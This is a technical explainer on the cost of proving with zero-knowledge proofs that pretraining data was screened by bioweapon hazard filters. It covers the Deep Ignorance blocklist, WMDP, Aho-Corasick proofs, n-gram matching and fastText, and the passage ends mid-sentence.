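# The trade-off between a hazard filter's quality and the cost of proving it ran

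## What a filter proof has to show, and what makes it expensive

In pretraining, developers run a large language model over hundreds of billions of words, most of them from the web, and the model takes up much of the knowledge in them. Some of that text could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A hazard filter is a rule or a model that picks out this text so that the developer can delete it before training starts. Early evidence suggests that deletion works, at least on proxies for the real hazard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without filtering. The filtered models did clearly worse on questions about dangerous biology. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant papers. They could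 still use dangerous facts that a user put into the prompt.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this at a commercial laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how well the removal worked. Inspecting the data would help, but developers guard it closely. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it carried out a stated computation correctly without revealing anything else about the private data that went in.

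Proving that a filter ran takes computing time, and the amount depends on the filter. Checking a document against a list of forbidden words takes little computation, so proving that the check ran is comparatively quick. Running a language model on every document takes far more, and the proof has to cover all of it. If the filters that catch hazard text most accurately also take the longest to prove, a rule that requires proof could reward developers for choosing worse ones.

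### Scoring a filter

Most hazard filters give each document a score, and the developer removes every document whose score reaches a threshold. The score may be the number of listed terms in the document if the filter is a word list, and is usually an estimated probability that the document is hazardous if the filter is a neural classifier. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered data this way at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and adjusted the threshold to trade safety against usefulness.

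Recall and precision measure a filter's quality. Recall is the share of hazard text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that is hazard text. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

To illustrate the trade-off, the table applies one filter at three thresholds to an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000, or 1%, are hazard text. The 1% is a guess with some basis, because one of O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents when set to remove those it scored at 0.5 or more.

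| Threshold | Hazard documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Retained documents | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,800 | 70,200 | 920,000 | 98% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 11,000 | 980,000 | 90% | 45% | 0.60 |
| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 990,000 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

The high threshold has the best F1 score but lets 3,000 hazard documents into training, fifteen times as many as the low one. F1 counts both kinds of error equally, while someone worried about weapons will consider missed hazards worse and look at recall first. The developer has reason to care about precision, because the harmless documents a filter removes by mistake are likely to cover biology and chemistry that the developer's customers want the model to know.

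Unlike recall, precision also depends on how rare hazard text is. At the low threshold the filter wrongly removes about 7% of harmless documents. On a test set of 10,000 documents, 3,600 of them hazard documents, it removes 3,528 hazard documents and about 450 harmless ones, for a precision of 89%. On the full corpus, where hazard text is much rarer, its precision at the same threshold is 12%. Real test sets do contain this much hazard text. In O'Brien and colleagues' set, 10,809 of 30,330 documents were positives. However, the harmless documents in that set were harder than average, which lowers measured precision. They were largely biology papers, rewrites of papers, and web pages that a keyword list had already flagged.

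A large drop has occurred in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a general harmful-text classifier, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 graded 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe class. Opus confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and graded 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, spam and safety data sheets. Opus can misgrade documents too, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

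### The usual stand-in for weapons knowledge

Publishing a collection of weapons instructions to test filters on would be irresponsible, so researchers mostly use a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built it for more than $200,000 and describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An early version had 4,157 questions, but later counts are lower. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, gives 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

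The questions deliberately leave out the dangerous material and cover its precursors, components and neighbouring topics, on the theory that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the rest. Domain experts removed any question they thought sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls. The 122 biosecurity questions removed in this process became a private test. Two models scored about as well on them as on the public questions, both before and after Li and colleagues applied a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, though it rests on two models, and both sets of questions came from the same writing process.

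For filters, the papers behind the benchmark matter as much as its questions. Li and colleagues collected a "forget" set from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, and a "retain" set of general biology papers. The forget set includes the papers they used to write the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the forget set and 66,360 in the retain set. A developer can treat the forget papers as hazardous and the retain papers as harmless, and use these labelled examples to train a filter and measure its recall and precision. The developer can then use the questions to test the model trained on the filtered data.

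The biology questions and the labelled papers both have weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the questions, where random guessing would score 25%. They dropped 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, and kept 868. The labelled papers are almost all scientific articles, while a web corpus also holds lecture transcripts, news stories and exam questions. A filter can reach high recall on journal papers and miss the same facts in a forum post. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.

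WMDP also tests knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites earlier studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over a control group with only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar gap in newer biology evaluations, where gains in information are large but gains across the whole chain of work that a weapon requires are low and uncertain. The benchmark is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the chemistry questions but cautions that performance on a forced-choice test does not directly establish a capability for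 chemical misuse. For a hazard filter, "98% recall" therefore nearly always means 98% of papers that resemble the sources of WMDP.

### How a proof works

The developer is the prover, who makes the proof, and the verifier who checks it might be a regulator, an auditor or another government. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of a simpler kind of machine-learning model, lists the properties that such proofs need. An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness). Except with negligible probability, a prover can get a proof accepted only if it holds data that make the statement true (soundness). The verifier learns only that such data exist (zero knowledge). In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about trained language models, soundness prevents the trainer from substituting weights that it never committed to. Similarly, a developer who has committed to one filter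 could not secretly run another.

The promise is a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a body of data. One common construction is a Merkle tree. The developer computes a hash, a short scrambled digest, of each piece of the data, then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing one letter of one document changes the final hash. The developer publishes this final hash and can later *open* the commitment at chosen places, showing that a given value is where the developer claims without revealing the rest of the data.

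Next the developer rewrites the filter's computation as equations over a finite field, which in the simplest case is the whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime. The values of all the intermediate steps make up the witness, and the proof shows that the developer knows a witness that satisfies every equation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, single out two techniques that, along with commitments, recur throughout proofs of neural networks.

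Sumcheck deals with long sums, which account for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Suppose the developer claims that 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10. Write the four numbers as two rows, with (3, 1) as row 0 and (4, 2) as row 1. The row totals are 4 and 6, and the developer sends the straight line 4 + 2X, which takes those values at X = 0 and X = 1. The verifier checks that 4 and 6 add up to 10, then picks a random number, say 5, where the line's value is 14. The developer extends each column in a straight line to row 5, so the first column (3, 4) reaches 8 and the second (1, 2) reaches 6. The remaining claim is that 8 + 6 = 14, which involves two numbers instead of four. The second round uses the line 8 − 2X, which takes the values 8 and 6 at X = 0 and X = 1. If the verifier picks 3, the line's value is 2, and the verifier checks this number against the commitment to the original four.

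A developer who claimed 11 would have to send a false line, and two different lines cross at one point at most. The false claim goes undetected in a round only if the verifier's random number, drawn from an enormous range, falls on that crossing. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. The verifier does very little work, but the developer has to pass over all the remaining terms in every round.

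A lookup argument covers steps that are hard to express as sums and products. The parties agree on a table, and the developer proves that every value used in those steps appears in it. A filter needs something like this at its threshold, because numbers that wrap round have no natural order and "less than" is not an equation. Suppose the filter removes any document that scores 500 or more. For each retained document, the developer subtracts the score from 499 and proves that the result is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535. A score of 412 gives 87, which is in the table. A score of 530 gives −31, which wraps round to a number just below the prime, far outside the table. According to Xia and colleagues, the work of proving grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

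### Why proving costs more than running

Anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but making one is slow. In one system that Xia and colleagues reviewed, proving a step of fine-tuning took about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Proving that a filter ran takes a lot of computation partly because of the arithmetic involved. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk. Proofs compute with field elements, which are 31 to 64 bits wide in recent proof systems and about 256 bits wide in others, and each 256-bit multiplication requires many smaller ones. Until very recently, provers running on graphics processors did not use the tensor cores that do most of the multiplication in AI.

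Another source of overhead is bookkeeping. A model normally discards most intermediate values after using them, but a proof has to account for each one. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocated about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover worked through the model layer by layer. When the witness (the record of these values) doesn't fit in memory, the prover must also keep moving data back and forth, which takes more time.

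Commitments add more computation, because the prover has to either encode and hash all the committed data or run a comparably heavy calculation on it using elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of one hash-based scheme in which committing to about 268 million values (2^28, or 1.1 gigabytes) and proving the result took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

The work of proving the arithmetic and the bookkeeping grows with the amount of computation the filter does on each token, which is almost none for a word list and billions of multiplications for a large language model. Committing to the text adds work whichever filter is used.

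### The claim to be proved

To make "we filtered our data" precise enough to prove, the developer first publishes two commitments: *C*, to the documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ that it keeps for training, and *K*, to a filter *F* and its threshold *t*. The claim to prove is that the developer knows documents matching *C* and a filter and threshold matching *K* such that each document passes the filter, meaning *F*(*d*ᵢ) < *t* for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

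This claim does not cover removed documents, so the developer need not prove anything about them. Deleting a document cannot make the claim false, whether the developer dropped it as hazard text, as a duplicate or by mistake. The developer also does not need to commit to the raw data it started from. Removing too much puts no hazard text into the model, though a verifier who wanted to rule it out would need a stronger claim.

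The prover therefore has to do work only for the documents the developer keeps. Since hazard text is rare, the developer keeps most of what it started with, and filtering does little to shorten the proof. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus had 409,935,485 documents, and their strictest filter removed 8.42% of them, so a proof for that filter would still have to cover about 375 million. If it is unusually hard to prove that a document passes the filter, the developer can discard that document and prove nothing about it.

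*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes close to this kind of claim. It ties a proof of fine-tuning to a policy on which data the trainer may use, and the proof fails if the trainer swaps in a sample the policy does not allow. The proof covers the training as well as the choice of data, whereas the filter claim concerns only the corpus.

The proof for any filter has to show, token by token, that the filter read the text under the commitment. Otherwise a developer could run the filter on a clean corpus and commit to a dirty one. The 463-second measurement gives a rough estimate of 1.7 microseconds per token, since each value in it takes four bytes, enough to hold a token's number in the model's vocabulary. At that rate, O'Brien and colleagues' 500 billion pretraining tokens would take one server about ten days, and many servers could split the job. Training their model took about 15,600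 hours of graphics-processor time, so this part of the proof looks manageable. The estimate rests on one measurement of one scheme and leaves out the work of marking where documents begin and end. A developer who had fixed its corpus earlier with an ordinary file hash would probably need much more computation, because the proof would have to recompute that hash in field arithmetic.

A valid filter proof does not show that the developer trained its model on the committed corpus. Proofs of training address that, but *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work of this kind assumes the committed dataset is authentic, and it puts a provider who forges the dataset outside its threat model. A filter proof and a proof of training would each cover part of what the other assumes.

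The proof also does not show that the filter is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term computational integrity for the assurance that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input, and treats whether the program does what people wanted as a separate question. An empty word list passes every document, and a proof that the developer applied it would be valid and take very little computation. If the commitment hides the filter, the verifier cannot see that the list is empty.

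A verifier could ask for the filter's results on a labelled test set, but a good score there can be misleading too. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents, which they made by having a language model answer WMDP questions and harmless science questions. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions, reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for a smaller fine-tuned one. But when they filtered pretraining data with the small classifier and then the large one, the resulting model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. They suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

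## A blocklist: the 6,178 terms of the Deep Ignorance study

The simplest hazard filter is a word list, or blocklist, and O'Brien and colleagues built one for biology. Their strongest filter removed every document the list flagged. In other versions, a neural classifier checked the flagged documents before any were removed. The word search runs on ordinary processors and is easy to split across machines.

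### Building the list

O'Brien and colleagues started from the forget papers, the biology articles behind WMDP. They gave 15,231 of them to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for specialised terms, such as the names of organisms, compounds, diseases and laboratory methods. They told the model to leave out everyday English, words that many sciences share, and words that the Covid-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus".

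Elsewhere the paper gives the source as all 24,453 forget papers, rather than the 15,231 in the training portion. A list drawn from all of them would include terms from the papers later used to test it. The smaller figure comes from the more detailed account and is probably right.

Llama then looked at each term on its own and judged whether it was relevant to biological risk. After that, O'Brien and colleagues removed terms that are common throughout biology. If *F* is the number of forget papers that contain a term and *R* is the number of general biology papers that contain it, they kept the term only if *F* ÷ (*F* + *R*) was at least 40%. They chose this cut-off by trying several on validation data. Their training data had 15,231 forget papers and 59,041 harmless ones, so a term equally common in both kinds would have a share of about 21%. To reach 40%, it has to be about 2.6 times as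 common in the forget papers. (The paper also describes the rule as a ratio of forget papers to general papers. Read that way, 0.4 would admit terms with a share as low as 29%.)

The final blocklist has 6,178 terms. The paper prints a random sample of 100, which includes names of viruses such as "phlebovirus" and "newcastle disease virus". The sample also includes "memory b cells", "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that ordinary laboratories use to copy DNA. It includes "coronaviruses" as well, although the prompt had ruled out "coronavirus".

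Many harmless pages mention one blocklist term, so the filter flags a document only if it contains two or more. In one sentence, Deep Ignorance says "more than two", which would let through documents with exactly two. The text mostly supports "two or more", but a developer would have to settle on one version to prove that it had applied the rule.

### What the 98% recall figure measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents. The first contained forget papers, general papers and rewrites of both, and the second added web pages.

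| Test set | Hazard documents | Harmless documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| WMDP documents and web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

On the first set, these percentages mean that the list missed about 194 hazard documents and wrongly flagged about 6,860 harmless ones, or 53% of the harmless documents. This false-alarm rate is high, but the harmless documents were mostly about biology.

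The same calculation for the second set again gives about 194 missed hazard documents, and about 6,640 more false alarms. The added web pages included 6,637 harmless ones, so the list flagged every web page in the test, hazardous or not. This was inevitable, because the test used only web pages that the list had already flagged. That choice caused the small rise in recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, and the web pages provide no evidence about what the list misses.

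Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages for the project and judged 11.4% of them to be hazard text, even though its prompt told it to count borderline cases as hazardous. If those pages are typical, roughly eight in nine of the 34.5 million pretraining documents the blocklist flagged were harmless. Among the documents that the two-stage version removed, O'Brien and colleagues found a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. Both must have contained at least two listed terms to reach the classifier.

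The WMDP half of the test does measure misses, but on text that suits a word list. The test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, and share their subjects and vocabulary. Three-quarters of the hazard documents are rewrites of those test papers by a smaller Llama model, and the prompts for articles and lectures told it to keep all the technical terminology. The rewriting changed the style but mostly preserved the words on the list. Hazard text in plain words, in Russian or with misspelt names would be a much harder test.

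Nobody knows how much hazard text in the web corpus contains fewer than two listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's performance on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been difficult. The next table shows how much depends on this unknown amount, assuming that the list caught about 3.9 million hazard documents (11.4% of 34.5 million) and passed 375 million documents in total.

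| Share of passed documents that are hazard text | Hazard documents missed | Recall on the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 million | 51% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because even among pages that contained two listed terms, Llama found only one in nine to be a hazard document. Either of the first two rows seems possible. O'Brien and colleagues argue that recall must have been sufficient because models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on questions about the subject. This is fair evidence of recall on the facts the questions cover, which came from the same papers.

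Checking the passed documents directly looks feasible. The project had already labelled 75,000 flagged pages, and a random sample of the same size from the passed documents would contain about 75 hazard documents if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. The labelling model would have to be very accurate, though. If it wrongly called 1% of harmless pages hazardous, it would add about 750 false alarms to the 75 real cases, and experts would have to read them all.

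### Searching for every term in one pass

A simple program would search for one term at a time, reading each document 6,178 times. Aho and Corasick published a faster method in 1975. It reads the document once and tracks a single state, which records how much of any listed term the most recent characters spell out.

Take a list of three terms: "spore", "porin" (a protein in bacterial membranes) and "rna". The possible states are the beginnings of these terms, from "s", "sp" and "spo" up to the complete words. With a start state for "nothing yet", there are 14 in all. Now run the sentence "Is cyclosporin RNA?" through them in lower case. The first eight characters, up to "cyclo", lead nowhere. The "s" of "is" briefly opens the way to "spore", and the following space closes it. The rest goes like this:

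| Character | State before | State after | Term completed | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | start | s | | 0 |
| p | s | sp | | 0 |
| o | sp | spo | | 0 |
| r | spo | spor | | 0 |
| i | spor | pori | | 0 |
| n | pori | porin | porin | 1 |
| (space) | porin | start | | 1 |
| r | start | r | | 1 |
| n | r | rn | | 1 |
| a | rn | rna | rna | 2 |
| ? | rna | start | | 2 |

When the search reaches the letter "i", it has matched the first four letters of "spore", and "i" rules that word out. But the last three letters matched, "por", also begin "porin", so the search moves straight to "pori" without going back. The automaton (the set of states and moves) includes all such jumps, worked out in advance.

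The filter counts two matches in the sentence, so it flags the sentence. The first match is spurious, since cyclosporin is a drug for transplant patients and is unrelated to porins. The developer can match only whole words by treating punctuation as spaces and storing each term with a space at either end.

### Proving the search

Each step of the search is a lookup in a table fixed in advance. The toy table has 14 states and 27 symbols (26 letters and one symbol for everything else), so it needs 14 × 27 = 378 rows, one for each pair. Each row holds the current state, the symbol, the next state, and a 1 if a term ends there or a 0 if not. For a document of *n* characters, the developer commits to the sequence of states and uses a lookup argument to show that all *n* rows (*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁, *m*ᵢ) are in the table. The developer also shows that *s*₁ is the start state and that the characters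 *c*ᵢ are those of the committed document. Each row begins in the state where the previous one ended, so the developer cannot skip a blocklisted term.

The two-term rule also requires a running total of the *m*ᵢ. A retained document must finish with a total *T* of 0 or 1, the only values that satisfy *T* × (*T* − 1) = 0. "Is cyclosporin RNA?" finishes with *T* = 2, which makes the left side 2, so no valid proof exists. "Is cyclosporin DNA?" finishes with *T* = 1 and passes.

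This total counts matches, while O'Brien and colleagues' rule seems to count different terms. A page that mentions filoviruses five times contains one listed term, but its total would be 5. To fix this, the table can give the completed term's identifying number instead of 1. For each document, the developer then names one permitted term *k* and proves *m*ᵢ × (*m*ᵢ − *k*) = 0 at every character, so that every match is a match for *k*. The developer leaves out of the table any row where two different terms end at the same character, so a document that needs that row cannot pass.

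The real list gives a larger table. The 100 sample terms average about 18 characters, so 6,178 terms have about 110,000 characters, and the automaton has at most about that many states. With some 60 symbols for letters, digits, Greek letters and punctuation, the full table has about 7 million rows. A developer could shrink it to a few hundred thousand rows by storing only the moves that extend a term, plus one fallback move per state. Some characters would then take several lookups, though the average would stay below two. For a corpus of trillions of characters, the full table is probably the better choice, because its size adds work only once, while extra lookups add work throughout the corpus.

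Text from the web also needs cleaning up, or normalising, before the search. The listed terms are in lower case and the text is not, but handling this adds almost no work if the table's row for "R" does the same as its row for "r". Characters the filter should ignore, such as the invisible hyphens that mark possible line breaks, can have rows that leave the state unchanged. So can a double space or a line break in the middle of "viral assembly". Normalising takes more work when it has to look at several characters together, for example to decode web-page markup or to treat "hybridisation" and "hybridization" as the same word. It is easier to add spelling variants to the list.

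If the developer has committed to tokens, it also has to turn them back into characters. A second table can hold the spelling of every token in the vocabulary, which adds about one lookup per token.

Proofs of this kind usually assume that both sides know the table. A developer might prefer to keep its list of 6,178 terms secret, because it would show others what to search for. The developer could commit to the table and prove once that it correctly encodes a committed list. The computation for that proof depends on the size of the list and is negligible compared with searching a large corpus.

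### Why a clean document takes longer to prove

A developer can prove that a document contains two listed terms by opening the commitment at just those two places, about 36 characters in all for terms of average length. Proving that a document contains fewer than two requires accounting for essentially every character, because a skipped paragraph could contain listed terms without changing the proof. Gaps shorter than any listed term would be safe to skip, but the sample includes five-character terms such as "ul131", so skipping them would save little.

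*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this difference. It proves that a private document matches, or does not match, a public regular expression, which is a notation for text patterns. A word list is a simple case. Reef's automaton can skip forward where the pattern allows any text, so it can prove that a document of any length contains an "a" and somewhere later a "b" by checking two characters. It has to check every character to prove that the document contains only "a" and "b".

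In one test, Reef took under 30 seconds on a 16-core server to produce a proof for a DNA sequence of 32.3 million letters, using patterns that fix only a few letters at known positions. That is less than a microsecond per letter, but the figure does not transfer to a blocklist because Reef skipped nearly all the letters. Angel and colleagues report that Reef generally does worse when the pattern closely resembles the document, as in their tests on redacted emails, because there is less to skip.

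The Reef application closest to a hazard filter is a check on web addresses. A computer looks up an address in encrypted form and proves to the network's administrator that the address is not on a list of forbidden patterns. The document is only 128 characters long, and the automaton has 36 states. Reef makes a full pass over its tables at each step of the proof, which is manageable for automata of up to about 117,000 moves, the largest in the tests. With a 7-million-row table, each step would have to cover many characters to be worth the pass. But Reef works through a document in small steps and never used more than 5.1 gigabytes of memory, which would help with long documents.

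Skipping text also requires a commitment that the developer can open at one passage without hashing the rest. Londhe, Gupta and colleagues faced this problem with signed emails in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (2026). The mail server's signature covers a SHA-256 hash, which processes text block by block and feeds each result into the next, so nobody can verify one passage without hashing the text around it. Their system therefore hashes the message inside the proof but doesn't search all of it there. The prover finds a matching path through the automaton beforehand and proves only that each move along it is legal, so the work of proving the search grows with the length of the matched text, not the email.

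The system proves a claim about an email in as little as 3.8 seconds on a laptop, two to six times as fast as the project's earlier method. The 3.8 seconds include checking the signature and the hash, so the search time per character can't be calculated from that figure. The saving would disappear for a blocklist, because the path that shows a document to be clean runs from its first character to its last. The system also allows automata with several possible moves from the same state. On such an automaton, one path that avoids every listed term does not rule out another path that finds one. Aho and Corasick's automaton has only one path for each document, so a path that avoids every listed term proves that the document contains none of them.

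### What the closest system cost

*Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language*, by Raymond, Evers and colleagues, presents zkreg, the system that most resembles a blocklist proof. It proves that a file contains none of the signatures that ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, uses to recognise malware. The researchers turned the signatures into 110,692 fixed strings by cutting up the more complicated patterns and discarding very short pieces because they caused false alarms. The resulting Aho–Corasick automaton has 342 million moves and 19 million states, about 170 times as many states as an automaton for the biology list would need.

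An automaton of that size is too big to write into the equations for each file. Instead, zkreg collects the distinct states and moves that a file uses and proves that they all belong to the published set. Most files never match more than the beginning of any signature, so Raymond and colleagues saved further work by publishing smaller sets in advance, each containing the states within a given distance of the start. For a typical file, zkreg proves membership in one of these smaller sets, then proves that the smaller set is part of the full one.

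They ran it on all 2,479 program files in a version of the Linux operating system, 747 megabytes in total. The proofs took 54 hours on four servers with 112 virtual processors each and cost $1,350 in cloud computing. Anyone can verify the combined 1.96-megabyte proof in 6.5 seconds.

The zkreg figure of $1,350 for 747 million bytes is about $1.80 per million characters of English text, where a character usually takes one byte. At four characters to a token, that is about $7 per million tokens, or more than $3 million for the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter kept. Their computing contract for pretraining all the models in the study was $476,000. But much of the zkreg figure comes from the size of the virus list, as the times for individual files show. The times below are for the whole cluster and divide the time for one slow step among the files processed together.

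| File size | Furthest distance from the start | Proving time | Time per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobytes | 10 | 37.6 s | 574 µs |
| 1 megabyte | 10 | 94.5 s | 90 µs |
| 1 megabyte | 300 | 314.2 s | 300 µs |

The second file is sixteen times as long as the first but took only two and a half times as long to prove. About 30 seconds of each proof went to proving membership in the smaller set, and that time depends on the size of the set and hardly at all on the file. The third file matched a long way into a signature, so it needed a much larger set and took over three times as long as the second. A biology list has far fewer states, so it would avoid most of this time.

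The first two files differ by 983,040 bytes and 56.9 seconds of proving time, so the text itself takes about 58 microseconds per character on four servers, or about 230 microseconds of one server's time. A blocklist proof could avoid some of this work or do it with less computation. zkreg uses 124 equations per byte, of which 30 describe the automaton, 34 encrypt and hash the file, and 60 remove duplicates from the list of states and moves. A lookup argument would make the last group unnecessary, and Raymond and colleagues suggest replacing their membership proof with one. If proving time fell in proportion to the number of equations, the automaton alone would take about 56 microseconds of server time per character, or about 220 per token.

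A modern hash-based proof system might do better. For each character, the developer has to commit to at least three numbers: the character, the next state and the number of any completed term. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 1.7 microseconds per committed value, which gives about 5 microseconds per character, or 20 per token. This is closer to a lower limit than a forecast, because it leaves out most of the lookup argument and nobody has published a blocklist proof at this scale. It is still about twelve times the time needed to commit to the tokens alone, mostly because a blocklist works on characters and a token has about four of them.

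## N-gram matching and fastText: filters that add up word scores

N-gram matching compares documents directly with a collection of hazard text, so no one has to choose terms as they would for a blocklist. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) formally defines a filter that keeps a document only if none of its n-grams is in *S*, the set of all n-grams in the hazard text. In practice, a program stores *S* in a hash table and checks each n-gram in a document against it.

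Developers mostly use this method to remove benchmark questions from training data, so that a model can't score well by having seen the answers. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) credits the GPT-3 models with making it standard practice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares the procedures disclosed by seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Every method they name compares wording, with *n* between 10 and 20. Only the Gemini 2.5 release mentions matching by meaning, without naming a method.

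Changing one word breaks every n-gram that contains it. A 200-word passage has 191 ten-word n-grams, and replacing every tenth word, 20 in all, breaks all of them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that n-gram matching tends to miss rephrased test questions, and it can also miss translated ones.

A smaller *n* makes the filter stricter. The passage with 20 replaced words still has 140 of its 198 three-word n-grams. But short n-grams are often common phrases, as *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) points out. A filter that removed every document sharing the phrase "the presence of" with a virology paper would remove much of the corpus.

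If a developer used the WMDP forget papers as the forbidden text and set *n* to 10, the filter would catch little besides copies and long quotations of those papers. It would probably miss most of the rewritten papers in O'Brien and colleagues' test set, which keep the technical terms but not the sentences. Nobody seems to have tried this setup.

### Proving that a document shares no n-gram

As with a blocklist, a proof that a document is clean must cover the whole document. The developer has to show that none of its n-grams are in a very large set.

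Earlier proposals handle one record at a time. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) suggests proving that a dataset and a given record have nothing in common, then committing to the dataset. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses a path through a hash tree of deletions to prove that a deleted record is not in the training data. Assuming 8,000 tokens per paper, the forget papers contain about 200 million n-grams, so a tree over them would need paths about 28 hashes long. The developer would need such a path for every token in the corpus, which is far too much work.

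A sorted list needs much less. The developer first turns each n-gram into a single number, or fingerprint, by treating its tokens as digits. With three-token n-grams and base 10, the tokens 4, 7 and 2 give 472. When the window moves to the token 9, the new fingerprint is 10 × 472 − 1,000 × 4 + 9 = 729. This update adds almost nothing to the proof because it uses only addition and multiplication by constants. A real system would use a large random base and take the results modulo a 64-bit prime.

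Next the developer sorts the forbidden fingerprints and makes a table of neighbouring pairs. If the fingerprints are 120, 455 and 803, the rows are (120, 455) and (455, 803). To show that 472 is not forbidden, the developer proves that (455, 803) is a row of the table and that 472 lies strictly between the two numbers. The developer proves the second part by showing that 472 − 455 − 1 = 16 and 803 − 472 − 1 = 330 are both in the table of numbers from 0 to 65,535. No such proof exists for 455, because with either row one of the differences is −1, which is not in that table.

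Two different n-grams can share a fingerprint, but this can only cause false alarms, because a forbidden n-gram always has a forbidden fingerprint. With 200 million forbidden 64-bit fingerprints, a corpus of 500 billion tokens would produce about five accidental matches, and the developer could drop those documents.

Real differences are much larger than 65,535, so the developer would split each one into three 16-bit pieces. The developer would then commit to seven values per token, the six pieces and the token itself. At the 1.7 microseconds per committed value that Xia and colleagues cite, this takes about 12 microseconds per token.

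### How fastText classifies a document

FastText learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise hazard text that was not in its training data. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a fast alternative to neural networks. Each word has a vector, a list of perhaps 100 numbers learned in training. To classify a document, fastText averages its words' vectors and multiplies the average by a set of weights for each class to get that class's score. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

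An average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same result. Joulin and colleagues recovered some of the order by also giving vectors to pairs of adjacent words, which improved accuracy by 1–4% on their sentiment tests. With pairs, fastText's accuracy was 92.5% on a set of news articles, against 91.3% for a deep convolutional network, and 60.2% on a set of Amazon reviews, against 63.0%. One pass through the Amazon training data took fastText 9 seconds on an ordinary processor and the deepest version of the network seven hours on a graphics card.

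Developers already run fastText on very large corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose training data started as 104 Common Crawl snapshots of the web. The model's developers used fastText to pick out English text. This was the slowest of their simple filtering steps, so they suggest running it last, on whatever the other steps leave. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes fastText classifiers for mathematics and web code, each trained on 500,000 positive and 500,000 negative examples. A hazard filter could use the same software, trained on different examples.

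### With two classes, the decision is a sum

Suppose a document has *N* features, meaning words and word pairs, with vectors *x*₁ to *x*_N. The classifier has weights *b*₁ for hazard text and *b*₂ for harmless text. The two class scores are

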